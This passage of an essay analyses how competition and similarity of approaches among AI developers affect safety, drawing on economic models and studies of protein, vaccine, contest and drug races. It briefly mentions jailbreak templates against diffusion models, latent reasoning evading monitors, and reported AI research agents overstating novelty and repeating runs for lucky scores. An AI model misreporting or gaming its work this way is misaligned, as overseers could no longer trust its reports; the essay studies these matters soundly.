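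As in the 2013 model, each team gives less weight to danger when it has more rivals. Here, though, the added competition reduces the variety of approaches, because every team adopts the same dangerous one. Laboratories with similar designs therefore haven't necessarily chosen the safest approach available.

### Less time for safety research

Pursuing several independent approaches also tends to make the first system arrive sooner. If each approach takes ten years on average, with exponentially distributed arrival times, four approaches produce their first system after an average of 2.5 years (10/4). That leaves 7.5 fewer years to study the system's dangers than a single approach would.

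Suppose the hazard of every approach begins at 20% and safety research halves it every five years. If the approaches' combined rate of success is *r* per year, the expected hazard of the first system is

20% × *r*/(*r* + *d*),

where *d* is the annual rate at which research reduces the hazard, here about 0.139. The value of *d* is smaller if researchers have to divide their time between approaches and discoveries about one don't help with another. The table assumes that they divide their time equally.

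| Approaches | Average wait | How far safety research transfers | Expected hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 years | No transfer needed | 8.4% |
| Four | 2.5 years | Completely | 14.9% |
| Four | 2.5 years | Half as useful for the other approaches | 16.4% |
| Four | 2.5 years | Not at all | 18.4% |

In this worked extension, moving from one approach to four parallel ones adds ten percentage points to the hazard. Even perfect transfer would remove at most 3.5 of these points, because the other 6.5 come from earlier arrival.

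The exponential distribution probably makes the difference in arrival times too large, since it allows any approach to succeed almost immediately. If each approach were equally likely to take anywhere from 8 to 12 years, the first of four would arrive after 8.8 years on average, only 1.2 years earlier than a single approach. The acceleration also depends on extra resources. If four approaches share the money and computers that one would have had, and each is four times slower as a result, the first system arrives after ten years on average under the exponential distribution, the same as with a single approach. A diverse field is most likely to shorten the time for safety research when each new approach attracts new investors.

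Extra years may be worth less than the table suggests, because researchers can't study some dangers until capable systems exist. A long wait with only weak systems to study could leave them poorly prepared for strong ones. The calculation applies better to problems researchers can work on in advance.

### Whether safety research transfers between approaches

Similarity saves research effort only if methods developed for one kind of system don't work on another. Recent studies of language and image models offer some evidence. Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that let each word draw directly on the words around it or before it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by studying its internal computations. It lists transferring these methods beyond transformers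 as an open problem.

Unlike a transformer, a state-space model such as Mamba compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, which it updates as it reads. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) asked whether the two designs nevertheless represent the same concepts. They used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a network's internal activity into "features", each ideally responding to one recognisable thing. For each of 12,288 features in a small Mamba model, they looked for the feature in a small transformer whose activity matched it most closely across ten million tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikipedia.

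Nagaraj and colleagues report that 99.98% of the Mamba features aligned with a feature in the transformer, but they chose the threshold for alignment after seeing the range of scores. The score is the number of tokens on which both features were active, divided by the number on which either was. Even the best pair scored only 0.41, so on 59% of the tokens where either feature was active, the other was not. They also did not measure how high the best scores would be by chance when each Mamba feature could be matched with any of 32,768 transformer features. The result is compatible with broad similarity, but it doesn't show that a detector built for one model would work on the other.

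The study also shows that transfer can be difficult in practice. The researchers could use a public autoencoder for the transformer, but had to train their own for Mamba because no robust public version existed for its middle layers. One Mamba feature responded to times in tables, slashes in web addresses and capital letters in Spanish text, while the closest transformer feature responded only to the line breaks after times in tables. A safety monitor that relied on such a mixed feature could raise many false alarms.

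Methods for controlling behaviour have been slower to transfer. Researchers have tried to steer Mamba with methods designed for transformers, such as adding a chosen pattern to the network's internal activity. But according to *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), interpretability research has led to few practical improvements in state-space models, while transformers have a broad set of effective steering methods. Steering can also fail to generalise without any change of approach. Barez and colleagues note that steering patterns often work less well on related tasks than on the task that produced them.

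Some tools need new mathematics. In image recognition, relevance propagation traces a network's answer back to the parts of the picture that influenced it. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) explains that image versions of Mamba need their own propagation rules, partly because Mamba multiplies signals together in ways the older rules handle poorly. Researchers can reuse the general idea, but they have to adapt it and check that the new explanations are right.

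Diffusion language models present a different problem. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, whereas a diffusion model starts with masked or scrambled text and fills it in over several passes. *A2D* (2025) points out that simple training to refuse harmful requests usually affects only the first few tokens of an ordinary model's answer. That can be enough if the model starts with a refusal and continues from there. But a diffusion model can fill in later parts of the answer first, and attackers have used specially designed templates to get harmful text from such models reliably. *A2D* described safety training for diffusion language models as largely underexplored. Safety work usually focuses on a token's position in the text and leaves out the successive passes, which *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) addresses.

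Evidence from models that reason in internal vectors is more encouraging. These models carry information from one step to the next as lists of numbers instead of written words, so a monitor that reads written reasoning has nothing to read. But *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that three kinds of interpretability probe found meaningful content in the vectors, and that researchers could steer the reasoning by changing them. The models had up to eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. So a change that defeats one form of oversight may leave another usable.

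Tests that examine only a system's behaviour should transfer most easily between approaches, because they need only its inputs and outputs. Barez and colleagues describe AI agents that investigate other models in this way, and report no clear gains from giving these agents current tools for looking inside a model. They also warn that a model's behaviour may not reveal deceptive reasoning. A field with several approaches could therefore share many of its tests but still need separate work on the dangers those tests miss.

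All these systems are neural networks, and the language models among them learn from similar kinds of text. The results provide much weaker evidence about transfer to a program with hand-written rules or a simulation of an animal brain. For approaches that different, the table's assumption of no transfer may be roughly correct for internal tools, though not for behavioural tests.

Concentrating on one approach has a drawback if that approach is unusually hard to understand. Barez and colleagues say that current mechanistic methods explain only a fraction of the behaviour of the models studied. Their survey also covers networks designed to be easier to interpret, including some that have relatively few active connections after training. Work on such networks takes time away from ordinary transformers, but if one became nearly as capable as a transformer, safety researchers might learn more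 from studying it for a year than from studying transformers for several.

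## What studies of real research races show

Much of the argument so far depends on the claims that teams work less carefully when they fear being beaten and that extra teams bring extra approaches. Researchers can check both claims outside AI, but few have. Hill and Stein mention only three notable earlier studies of innovation races that used data, including Josh Lerner's study of disk-drive makers. Their own *Race to the Bottom* offers the most direct evidence that competition makes research worse.

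### Haste and quality in structural biology

In the testing model described earlier, the decision about when to stop improving a project comes from *Race to the Bottom*. The paper's main prediction is that the most important projects will be the most hurried and the worst executed. Important projects bring more credit, so more scientists try to start them. Each scientist knows this and publishes sooner.

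Hill and Stein tested this on proteins whose structures scientists had worked out by X-ray crystallography. A scientist grows crystals of the protein, largely by trial and error, then fires X-rays at the crystals and records how the X-rays scatter. She then builds a model of the protein's atoms and adjusts it to fit the data until she judges the fit good enough. Better crystals and more patient fitting both produce a better structure.

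The sample contains 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, each the first that anyone had deposited for its protein. Hill and Stein combined three measures of quality:

- the finest detail visible in the X-ray data;
- how well the model fits a tenth of the data that the scientist set aside before building it;
- the share of the protein's building blocks that bend at unrealistic angles, which usually means the model contains an error.

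The Protein Data Bank calculates or checks all three measures, so scientists can't exaggerate them. The measures also describe how well a scientist did the work, regardless of how important the protein is.

To measure a project's potential, Hill and Stein predicted how often other papers would cite it, using only facts that scientists knew beforehand. These included which organism the protein came from and how many papers had already discussed the protein. The predictions explain about 18% of the variation in papers' citation rankings, so they are only a rough guide to what scientists expected.

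Hill and Stein then compared structures near the top of the range of potential (the 90th percentile) with those near the bottom (the 10th). Scientists at universities and companies were racing another team on about 10% of the high-potential structures and 6% of the low-potential ones. Scientists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, where the work usually took 1.8 years after they had collected the X-ray data. The high-potential structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

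The difficulty of solving important proteins seems to explain little of the gap in quality. When Hill and Stein controlled for the size of the protein, a good predictor of difficulty, the gap shrank by only about 10%. They also found that the same laboratory did worse work on its high-potential projects than on its others, so the gap does not arise just because careless laboratories choose important proteins.

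### Scientists with less reason to race

A better test compares these scientists with others who had less to gain from being first. Structural-genomics groups aimed to map as many kinds of protein as possible, and the National Institutes of Health funded much of the American work. These groups published papers on only about a fifth of their structures, while other scientists did so for more than 80% of theirs. The table compares work on high-potential and low-potential proteins in each group.

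| Difference between high-potential and low-potential proteins | University and company scientists | Structural-genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower |

The genomics groups spent longer on important proteins, while the other scientists hurried. Quality fell for important proteins in both groups, perhaps because the genomics groups also compete a little or because important proteins are harder in ways that size doesn't capture. Hill and Stein so attribute only the difference between the groups, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. They consider this a cautious estimate, but they assume that any extra difficulty of important proteins affects both groups equally.

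Structures in a recorded race took about five months less than others and were almost as good, which fits less well with the idea that competition lowers quality. Hill and Stein argue that a recorded race is a poor measure of how much competition a scientist feared. Their survey in *Scooped!* supports this, since the scientists surveyed greatly overestimated their chance of losing a race.

To get around the problem, the researchers compared human proteins, which attract more competition because of their medical uses, with proteins from other species. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. According to the estimates, that much extra competition shortens the work by about two months and lowers quality by about 0.2 standard deviations. That is a large loss of quality for such a small rise in recorded races, so either the records capture only a small part of the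 competition scientists feel, or human proteins also differ from others in some way that affects quality.

### What scientists say they would do

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. They told a randomly chosen group that another team was very probably working on a similar project, and told the rest that probably nobody was. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others.

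The scientists also said which of six checks they would make, such as repeating key experiments or reviewing their computer code. Expecting a rival lowered their average score for these checks by 3.4%. The effect was larger, between 5% and 10%, for repeating the main experiment and for running additional ones. Hill and Stein asked scientists in other fields the same questions and received 8,237 complete answers in all. Expecting a rival shortened the planned work in every field and reduced the planned checks in nearly all of them.

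Scientists with a rival said they would cut a third of the time but only a small share of the checks. They may plan to work longer hours or attempt a smaller project, or they may be reluctant to admit that they would skip checks. Similarly, an AI developer's shorter schedule does not by itself show how many precautions the developer has dropped.

### The cost of doing the work again

Other teams later restored much of the lost quality. When Hill and Stein replaced each first structure with the best version anyone deposited later, the loss shrank by about three-quarters. But an improved structure usually requires new crystals and a new experiment, and the best version took an average of 4.1 years to appear. In the meantime, a poor structure can delay other research. About 35% of the structures from university and company scientists were too coarse for designing drugs, by one common standard.

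Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the Protein Data Bank opened in 1971. They multiplied the number of repeated structures, between 18,963 and 54,816 depending on the definition, by a cost of $80,000 to $160,000 per structure.

The top of this range is much less certain than the bottom. About 34,000 of the repeats in the widest count brought no improvement in quality, so they are weak evidence that anyone was correcting hurried work. Counting only repeats that improved quality narrows the range to $1.5–3.3 billion. This narrower range still assumes that racing caused all those repeats, and it leaves out the benefit of having a rough structure sooner. But it also leaves out the harm from delays to later research, which is why Hill and Stein consider their range conservative.

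### A race in which everyone uses the same method

The competitors in these races are very similar, since they are all trying to find the structure of the same protein and everyone in the sample uses crystallography. A team that has grown good crystals is in much the same position as an AI laboratory with a working system. Each knows that its approach works and that a rival may be close, and has to decide how long to keep improving the result.

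Structural biologists once had a custom that relieved this pressure. When a team announced that it had crystals of a protein, others usually avoided working on that protein, so the team could take its time over the remaining, more predictable work. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, and structural biologists now keep their projects secret.

*Race to the Bottom* therefore supports the claim that fear of pre-emption leads teams that share an approach to cut careful work short. It can't show whether a second approach would have slowed the teams down, because none of them used one. The stakes were also lower than in AI development. A low-quality protein structure does not directly harm other people, and another team can correct it later, while a disaster caused by an AI system might be impossible to undo.

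### The race for a COVID-19 vaccine

The companies and institutes that raced to make a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020 used several approaches, and their products could have harmed many people. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used messenger RNA. AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson, Russia's Gamaleya institute and China's CanSino used modified viruses to carry genetic instructions into the body. China's Sinovac and Sinopharm used killed coronavirus, and Novavax used a manufactured protein.

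Most of these approaches trained the immune system to recognise the same target, the spike protein on the virus's surface, so they were less independent than they look. If that target had been a poor choice, most of the vaccines would probably have failed together.

Western regulators required strong evidence for Covid-19 vaccines. In June 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration asked for trials showing that a vaccine was at least 50% effective. In September the chief executives of nine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, jointly pledged to seek approval only after a large late-stage trial had shown their vaccine to be safe and effective. In October the agency added that companies seeking emergency authorisation had to observe at least half the participants for two months after their last dose.

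The rule affected the timetable. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, said in October that the company expected to have enough safety data in the third week of November, and Pfizer applied for authorisation that week. The agency authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

Some other governments allowed the use of vaccines before late-stage trial results were available. China approved CanSino's vaccine for its armed forces in June and began giving other vaccines to selected groups in July. Russia registered the Gamaleya institute's Sputnik V in August, after its developers had tested it on 76 people. The United Arab Emirates authorised Sinopharm's vaccine for front-line workers in September.

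### Why the leading companies waited

The variety of technical approaches does not explain well why the companies waited. Pfizer and Moderna used nearly the same approach and finished within days of each other. The earlier models predict that the temptation to shorten testing is strongest in a race like this, yet both companies completed the required follow-up. Sputnik V belonged to the same family of vaccines as AstraZeneca's and Johnson & Johnson's, but Russia authorised it before it had late-stage results, while British and American regulators made the other two companies wait for theirs.

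These comparisons suggest that the enforced safety standard mattered more than the choice of approach. But the race also had room for several winners. Governments ordered doses from several companies before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and no company could have supplied the whole world, so finishing second was still profitable. The countries that authorised vaccines early may also have cared more than others about the prestige of being first. We can't know what Pfizer and Moderna would have done without the rule, and they may have made their pledge out of caution or because they feared the public would refuse a hurried vaccine. The case therefore can't separate the effects of having varied approaches, several winners and an enforced safety standard.

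The bar also did not prevent every mistake. AstraZeneca accidentally gave some trial participants half a dose. Hill and Stein think extreme time pressure likely caused the error, and they cite scientists who said it had weakened their confidence in the results.

Variety did help after the vaccines were in use. In 2021 doctors linked a rare but dangerous clotting disorder to the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines, which used the same technical approach. The disorder was too rare for trials with tens of thousands of participants to detect reliably. Denmark dropped both vaccines from its national programme and continued with messenger RNA vaccines, which were already in production. This shows the benefit of a ready alternative described in the previous section, but not that variety made any developer more careful beforehand.

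### Whether more competitors find better solutions

Extra competitors add variety only if they try something new, and in Letina's model they may instead copy the cheapest approaches. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, looked for signs of variety in the results of programming contests run by the company TopCoder.

TopCoder divided the programmers in each event into groups of up to 20. Every group had 75 minutes to solve the same three problems, and programmers competed for prizes and rank mainly within their own group. Faster solutions earned more points, but only if they passed automatic tests. Group sizes varied, with most between 15 and 20, partly because some people who signed up didn't appear. This variation let Boudreau and colleagues compare larger and smaller groups working on the same problem, after allowing for the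 members' skill. They studied 645 problems and 9,661 contests, counting each group's attempt at one problem as a contest.

In theory, adding competitors to a programming contest has two opposite effects. Each programmer is less likely to win and may therefore try less hard. But more attempts raise the chance that someone finds an unusually good solution. This benefit should be largest when nobody knows the best way to solve the problem.

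To identify such problems, Boudreau and colleagues counted the areas of knowledge each one required. In one problem, programmers had to work out how many playing cards to stack for the pile to reach a given distance over the edge of a table. This needed only simple mathematics, and 82% of the submitted answers were correct. Another problem, about basketball strategy, combined geometry, mathematics and the study of networks. Of the 338 programmers who opened it, only 47 submitted a solution that passed the tests.

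The table shows how scores changed with each extra competitor. The average score in the whole sample was about 283 points.

| Type of problem | Change in the average score | Change in the best score |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| One area of knowledge | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several areas of knowledge | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Extra competitors lowered the average score for both types of problem, but they lowered the best score only when the problem needed a single area of knowledge. The best score rose slightly for problems that combined several areas, but a rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a margin of error of nearly four points either way, so the true effect could be zero. The evidence is stronger that extra competitors do less harm to the best score when a problem is uncertain than when it is routine.

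Boudreau and colleagues inferred from the best scores that extra competitors had added useful attempts, but they did not record which methods the programmers used, so these attempts could have been new approaches or better versions of the same one. After a difficult contest, one programmer wrote that almost everyone had solved the main problem differently, but a single comment can't show how common this was.

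The study also found that the share of correct submissions fell by about 0.4 percentage points with each extra competitor, though this estimate was of borderline statistical significance. People may check their work less when they are less likely to win. In an AI race, lower effort could make the world safer if teams put less work into speed, or less safe if they put less work into testing.

*Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects an earlier theory in which all competitors try less hard as a contest grows. It shows that some experts may try harder, because extra entrants raise the score they have to beat. The TopCoder results don't show this, since high scores fell more than low ones. But Boudreau and colleagues caution that the scoring system could have produced this pattern, because a programmer who already scores close to zero has few points to lose.

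### Whether drug companies race at all

A contest organiser can make people compete for one prize, but companies working on similar problems may not behave as if they were racing. Cockburn and Henderson (1994) examined this in *Racing To Invest?*, using internal records from the research programmes of ten large drug companies.

Cockburn and Henderson's findings do not fit a simple winner-take-all race well. In such a race, each company should respond when a rival spends more, and a rival's success should leave fewer discoveries for everyone else. After allowing for events that affected all the companies, such as new scientific opportunities, they found only a weak relationship between one company's investment and another's. Companies also did better research when their rivals were doing well, which suggests that they learned from one another.

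These results don't prove that the companies ignored their rivals. Cockburn and Henderson point out that strategic competition can produce many patterns of investment, including ones in which rivals' investments are only weakly related. The results count mainly against extreme models in which companies match each other's spending and waste most of the prize. They are also a reason not to assume that firms with similar goals must be racing. Leading AI developers describe their situation as a race, but how they respond to one another still has to be established with evidence.

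### What companies learn when a rival fails

Drug companies respond when a rival's project fails, and their response depends heavily on the approach that project used. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed drug projects between 1997 and 2014 during phase II trials, which are usually the first major test of whether a drug works and is safe. He compared how often companies ended their own projects before and after a competitor ended one.

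| The rival's failed project | Effect on how often companies ended their own projects |
|---|---|
| Same technology, same disease | More than doubled |
| Same technology, different disease | 18% increase |
| Different technology, same disease | No change on average |

A rival's failure leaves more customers for the remaining drug companies, but it may also be a sign that their own drugs will fail for the same reason. Among companies using the same technology as the failed rival, this warning outweighed the prospect of more customers. The failure encouraged companies using a different technology to continue only if they had few other competitors.

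Similar projects might also end at about the same time even if companies learn nothing from one another, because each company discovers the same flaw for itself. Krieger checked for this in several ways and concluded that it does not explain the results. He estimates that companies would have spent a combined 420 more years (1,683 quarters) on phase II trials if they had not learned from one another's failures, and that this learning redirected more than $2 billion of research money.

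These responses show that companies treat results on the same approach as related, as the testing model assumed. In that model, a team whose system works infers that a rival on the same approach is also likely to succeed. Krieger instead observed companies inferring from a rival's failure that their own prospects were poor. However, he measured whether companies stopped, not whether they tested less thoroughly because a rival was close.

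### A reason to copy a rival's approach

Learning from failure also gives companies a reason to choose the same approach, which the simpler model of two teams and two approaches left out. Suppose two technologies each have a 30% chance of working. A company must pay 5 to start a project and 20 to finish it. It earns 100 if it alone succeeds and 50 if a rival also succeeds. The rival has already chosen one of the technologies. (This is a worked extension, based loosely on Krieger's model.)

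If the company learns nothing from its rival before it has spent all its money, it should choose the technology its rival isn't using. It then expects to gain 0.5, whereas it would lose 10 by copying its rival.

Now suppose the rival's result arrives before the company has to pay the 20. If the company has copied the rival, it learns from the result whether the technology works, so it continues only if the rival succeeds and expects to gain 4. If it has chosen the other technology, it can't learn from the rival's result whether its own project will work, so it expects to gain only 2. Copying is now the better choice for the company, although it lowers the chance that anyone succeeds from 51% to 30%.

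This reverses the simpler model's conclusion that a team would always leave a crowded approach for an equally promising one. Krieger's evidence fits the new result. Companies seemed more willing to test risky projects when more competitors were working on the same technology, which suggests that they valued the chance to learn from those competitors. An AI laboratory may likewise prefer a popular approach because its rivals' published failures save it money. The argument is weaker when laboratories hide their failures, or when they all finish so close together that none can wait for another's result.

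More recent work suggests that companies learn the most from rivals' novel projects. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, linked drug candidates to chemically similar drugs that came later. Novel candidates were more likely than incremental ones to lead to successful later drugs, but incremental candidates are easier to evaluate. A company that tries something new therefore has to do the harder evaluation itself, while its rivals share in what it learns. This resembles Dasgupta and Maskin's explanation for why competitors' projects are too similar, except that here the rivals gain knowledge instead of a better chance at the prize.

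An approach that is easier to evaluate could also be easier to test for danger, which would be an advantage of similarity. This is an inference, and it might not hold, because a company may find it easier to predict whether a familiar drug will sell than whether it will cause a rare injury.

### The measurement that is missing

None of these studies measures both how similar the competitors' approaches were and how carefully they worked. Hill and Stein measured the quality of work by teams that all used the same method. Krieger distinguished between technologies but studied whether companies ended their projects rather than how carefully they worked. Boudreau and colleagues recorded whether programmers' answers were correct but not how they had reached them. The central claim about AI races, that similar approaches lead to more safety cuts, therefore rests on models and on separate evidence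 for different steps in the argument.

The Protein Data Bank might allow a direct test of whether similarity between rivals' methods increases haste. Many scientists now determine structures with cryo-electron microscopy, which can image large molecules without first growing crystals, instead of crystallography. Researchers could compare crystallography teams whose closest rival also used crystallography with those whose closest rival used microscopy. If similarity increases haste, teams with a crystallography rival should deposit their structures sooner and with more errors. The comparison would have to account for the kind of protein, because microscopy works better on large ones, and for how much each team knew about its rival's method, since a team can't respond to a difference it is unaware of.

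Researchers could also test the models' predictions using drug trials, where the hazard is real. They could classify rival projects by disease and technology, as Krieger did, and then measure how many patients each company tested and for how long. Regulators' minimum requirements would hide part of any effect, so the most useful measure would be how much testing companies did beyond those minimums. The models predict that a company will do less of this extra testing when its closest rival uses the same technology, if the number of rivals and the value of the market are about the same.

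## How similar AI developers' approaches are today, and what policy could change

The closest rivals in AI use much the same technology. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all train very large neural networks on text, computer code and images, then improve them by reinforcement learning, in which a network attempts many tasks and a grader rewards its better attempts. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a model released in September 2026, OpenAI credits years of work on pre-training (the initial learning from data), reinforcement learning and alignment, a description that would fit any of its main competitors' models.

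The companies also share suppliers and people. Most AI developers buy Nvidia's chips, although Google designs its own and Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and researchers still move between the leading laboratories.

Outsiders know less about the differences, because companies keep most design details secret. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, called GPT-6 Astra "lightly looped", which probably means information passes through some of the network's layers more than once. This would be a change of architecture, but a small one compared with the difference between a language model and a simulation of an animal brain.

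The leaders are also close in ability. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. The two companies have different strengths. Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering.

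The gap between models is less steady on other measures. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do, and the same two models tied at 65% of the marks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported in November that one of their successors, Fable 5.2, was 17 points ahead of the other, although the two were still about level on the index.

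The race models compare a team's lead with what a rival would gain by dropping its precautions. These scores cannot be used directly in those models because nobody has published how many index points a laboratory would gain by skipping its tests. The scores do suggest that a competitor could overtake the leader with its next release, which is when saving a few weeks matters most.

### Laboratories trying something else

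Several well-funded laboratories have chosen other approaches. World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded, and AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun started after leaving Meta, are building world models. These systems learn how scenes and objects change, instead of learning mainly from text. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn mainly from their own experience.

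Each of the three raised about $1 billion in early 2026. Anthropic raised $30 billion that February, about ten times as much as the three together. A billion dollars is enough to find out whether an idea is promising, but it probably can't pay for a system on the leaders' scale.

These laboratories are also less independent of the leaders than their plans suggest. Their founders came from the same research community as the leaders. They also train neural networks on much the same chips, so a chip shortage or a basic limit of neural networks would hold everyone back. Google DeepMind builds world models alongside its language models, so at least one leader could switch quickly if world models turned out to be the better approach. The leader in Cabral's model switches in the same way to protect its position.

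For now, the newcomers probably add little to the leaders' fear of being overtaken, because they are much smaller and their approaches are unproven. That could change if one of them published a striking result that better-funded companies could copy.

### How AI research stopped diversifying

Researchers were worried about a loss of variety in AI research before chatbots became popular. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) identified the AI papers among 1.84 million from an online repository and sorted their content into 557 topics. They measured how evenly the research was spread across those topics and how much the topics differed.

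The variety of topics in AI research rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017, on measures that account for how much work each topic attracts. Most checks of this result showed a plateau after 2017, but some showed a slight decline. The number of papers kept growing quickly, and 60% of the AI papers in the collection, which ends in August 2020, appeared after 2018. Topics linked to computer vision and language grew, while the share of older work on symbolic reasoning shrank.

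Klinger and colleagues compared random samples of 1,000 papers with and without company authors, and found that the company samples were less varied on every measure. The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Among 188 of them, companies' research tended to be narrower than that of other organisations that published equally often, but in nine of the twelve calculations based on how evenly research was spread, the difference could have been due to chance. Google and Microsoft were among the organisations with the narrowest research, as were three universities, Stanford, MIT and Berkeley.

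The average organisation's research did not become narrower over the last three years of the data, and may have broadened slightly. Klinger and colleagues point out that the field can still stagnate if organisations all broaden into the same topics. Similarly, the laboratories in an AI race could each add a world-model project and remain as similar to one another as before.

The study is a limited guide to the present race. Its topics include both ways of building AI and uses of it, such as reading medical scans. A repeat of the study today would also miss much of the most important work, because the leading laboratories no longer publish how they build their best models.

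### What pushes approaches together

AI developers' approaches are similar partly because of an accident of hardware. Klinger and colleagues describe a "hardware lottery", computer scientist Sara Hooker's term for when an idea succeeds partly because suitable machines happen to exist. Many of the ideas behind today's neural networks date from the 1950s and 1980s, but they became practical at scale only in the 2010s, when researchers could run them on chips developed for video games. Their success then attracted money for better chips, larger datasets and more software for the same method. An approach that runs badly on those chips now starts far behind, even if the idea behind it is better.

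Predictability also favours the established approach. Singer and Garzino Demo point to scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with its size, its training data and the computing power spent on it. A company that asks investors for billions of dollars can use these laws to estimate what it will get for the money, while a company with an untested approach has no such forecast. Public rankings add to the pressure, because a laboratory that tops one attracts investors, staff and customers. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that this puts a laboratory at a disadvantage if it explores anything that the rankings don't reward.

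In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's stronger model. This can narrow the gap between them without the years of research that produced the stronger model. The new model may also inherit some of the stronger model's faults, which would make the two systems' failures more alike.

### What pushes them apart

Companies have begun to defend themselves against distillation. *Anthropic's replication tests signal a security threshold* (Linford, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic seals its Claude models' reasoning so that others can't use it for distillation. Such secrecy helps a leading company stay ahead and forces rivals to find their own methods. But if outside researchers can't read the reasoning either, they lose one way to check the model for dangerous intentions.

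Shortages can also lead to new designs. American export controls limit Chinese companies' access to the best chips, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek became known for designs that need less computing power, though these are still transformers. A shortage seems more likely to make a laboratory change parts of the common method than abandon it, because a completely different approach might need just as many chips.

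Cabral's models explain why laboratories that have fallen behind have the strongest motive to try something different. To do so, they need investors who will fund a gamble on an unfamiliar approach. The three newcomers show that such investors exist, but most laggards cannot start with a billion dollars and a famous scientist in charge.

### Whether AI-run research will narrow the field

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so the way they work could affect which approaches the field explores. So far, they are better at developing existing ideas than at finding new ones. Hong found that models working on research tasks reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

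Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested originality more directly. They asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one recently published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved about 35% of the human technique's improvement, but its method made training slower, and a fair comparison reduced the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement.

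The models' reports also overstated how new the work was and barely acknowledged the existing methods it used. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances of a lucky score. A laboratory that trusted such reports might think it was exploring several approaches when it was funding variations on one.

In the experiment behind *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two agents gave up their most ambitious aims on the first day and never fundamentally changed direction. They responded to criticism by adding caveats to their findings and carrying on. Both left more than half of one budget unspent, so a lack of money doesn't explain why they tried so little.

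Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. This could favour the established approach, where researchers already know what to measure. In the earlier example with two teams, approach A works 50% of the time and approach B 40% of the time, and the teams can settle on different approaches. Suppose AI researchers raise A's chance to 60% but do nothing for B. A team that leaves A would now expect 0.28 of the prize, less than the 0.30 it gets by staying. Both teams therefore choose A, and the chance that anyone succeeds falls from 70% to 60%, even though AI has improved one approach and harmed neither. If AI had raised both chances by a fifth, the teams could have stayed apart and the chance of success would have risen to 79%. (This is a worked extension.)

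A contributor to the online discussion *AI 144 Thanks for the Models* expected the opposite effect, because better coding models give small groups with unusual ideas a chance to automate some of their research. Unusual approaches often lack ready-made software, so easier programming could help these groups more than it helps the leading developers. But the same discussion notes that AI research may require enormous computing power, which small groups don't have.

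The evidence on originality comes from a handful of models and tasks, and may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye emphasise that recent models do far better than those from a year earlier. A more lasting concern is that competing laboratories may take advice from models that learned from the same scientific papers. Even original ideas would add little variety if every laboratory received the same ones, as when searchers in Nakajima's model copy a common clue.

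### A pledge that depended on rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic gave a rare public account of how competition had changed its safety policy. Since 2023, the company had promised to pause development and release if its models reached certain capability levels before it had adequate protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that promise with protections that the company will maintain whatever others do, and stronger ones that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone.

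Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. It argued that if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models. The company said this situation hadn't yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted one executive as saying it made little sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

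Anthropic gave a second reason that had less to do with rivals. Reaching a new capability level would have triggered expensive protections or a pause, so the company had a motive not to admit that a model had reached it. A developer faces a similar problem when it tests a system and has nothing else to sell.

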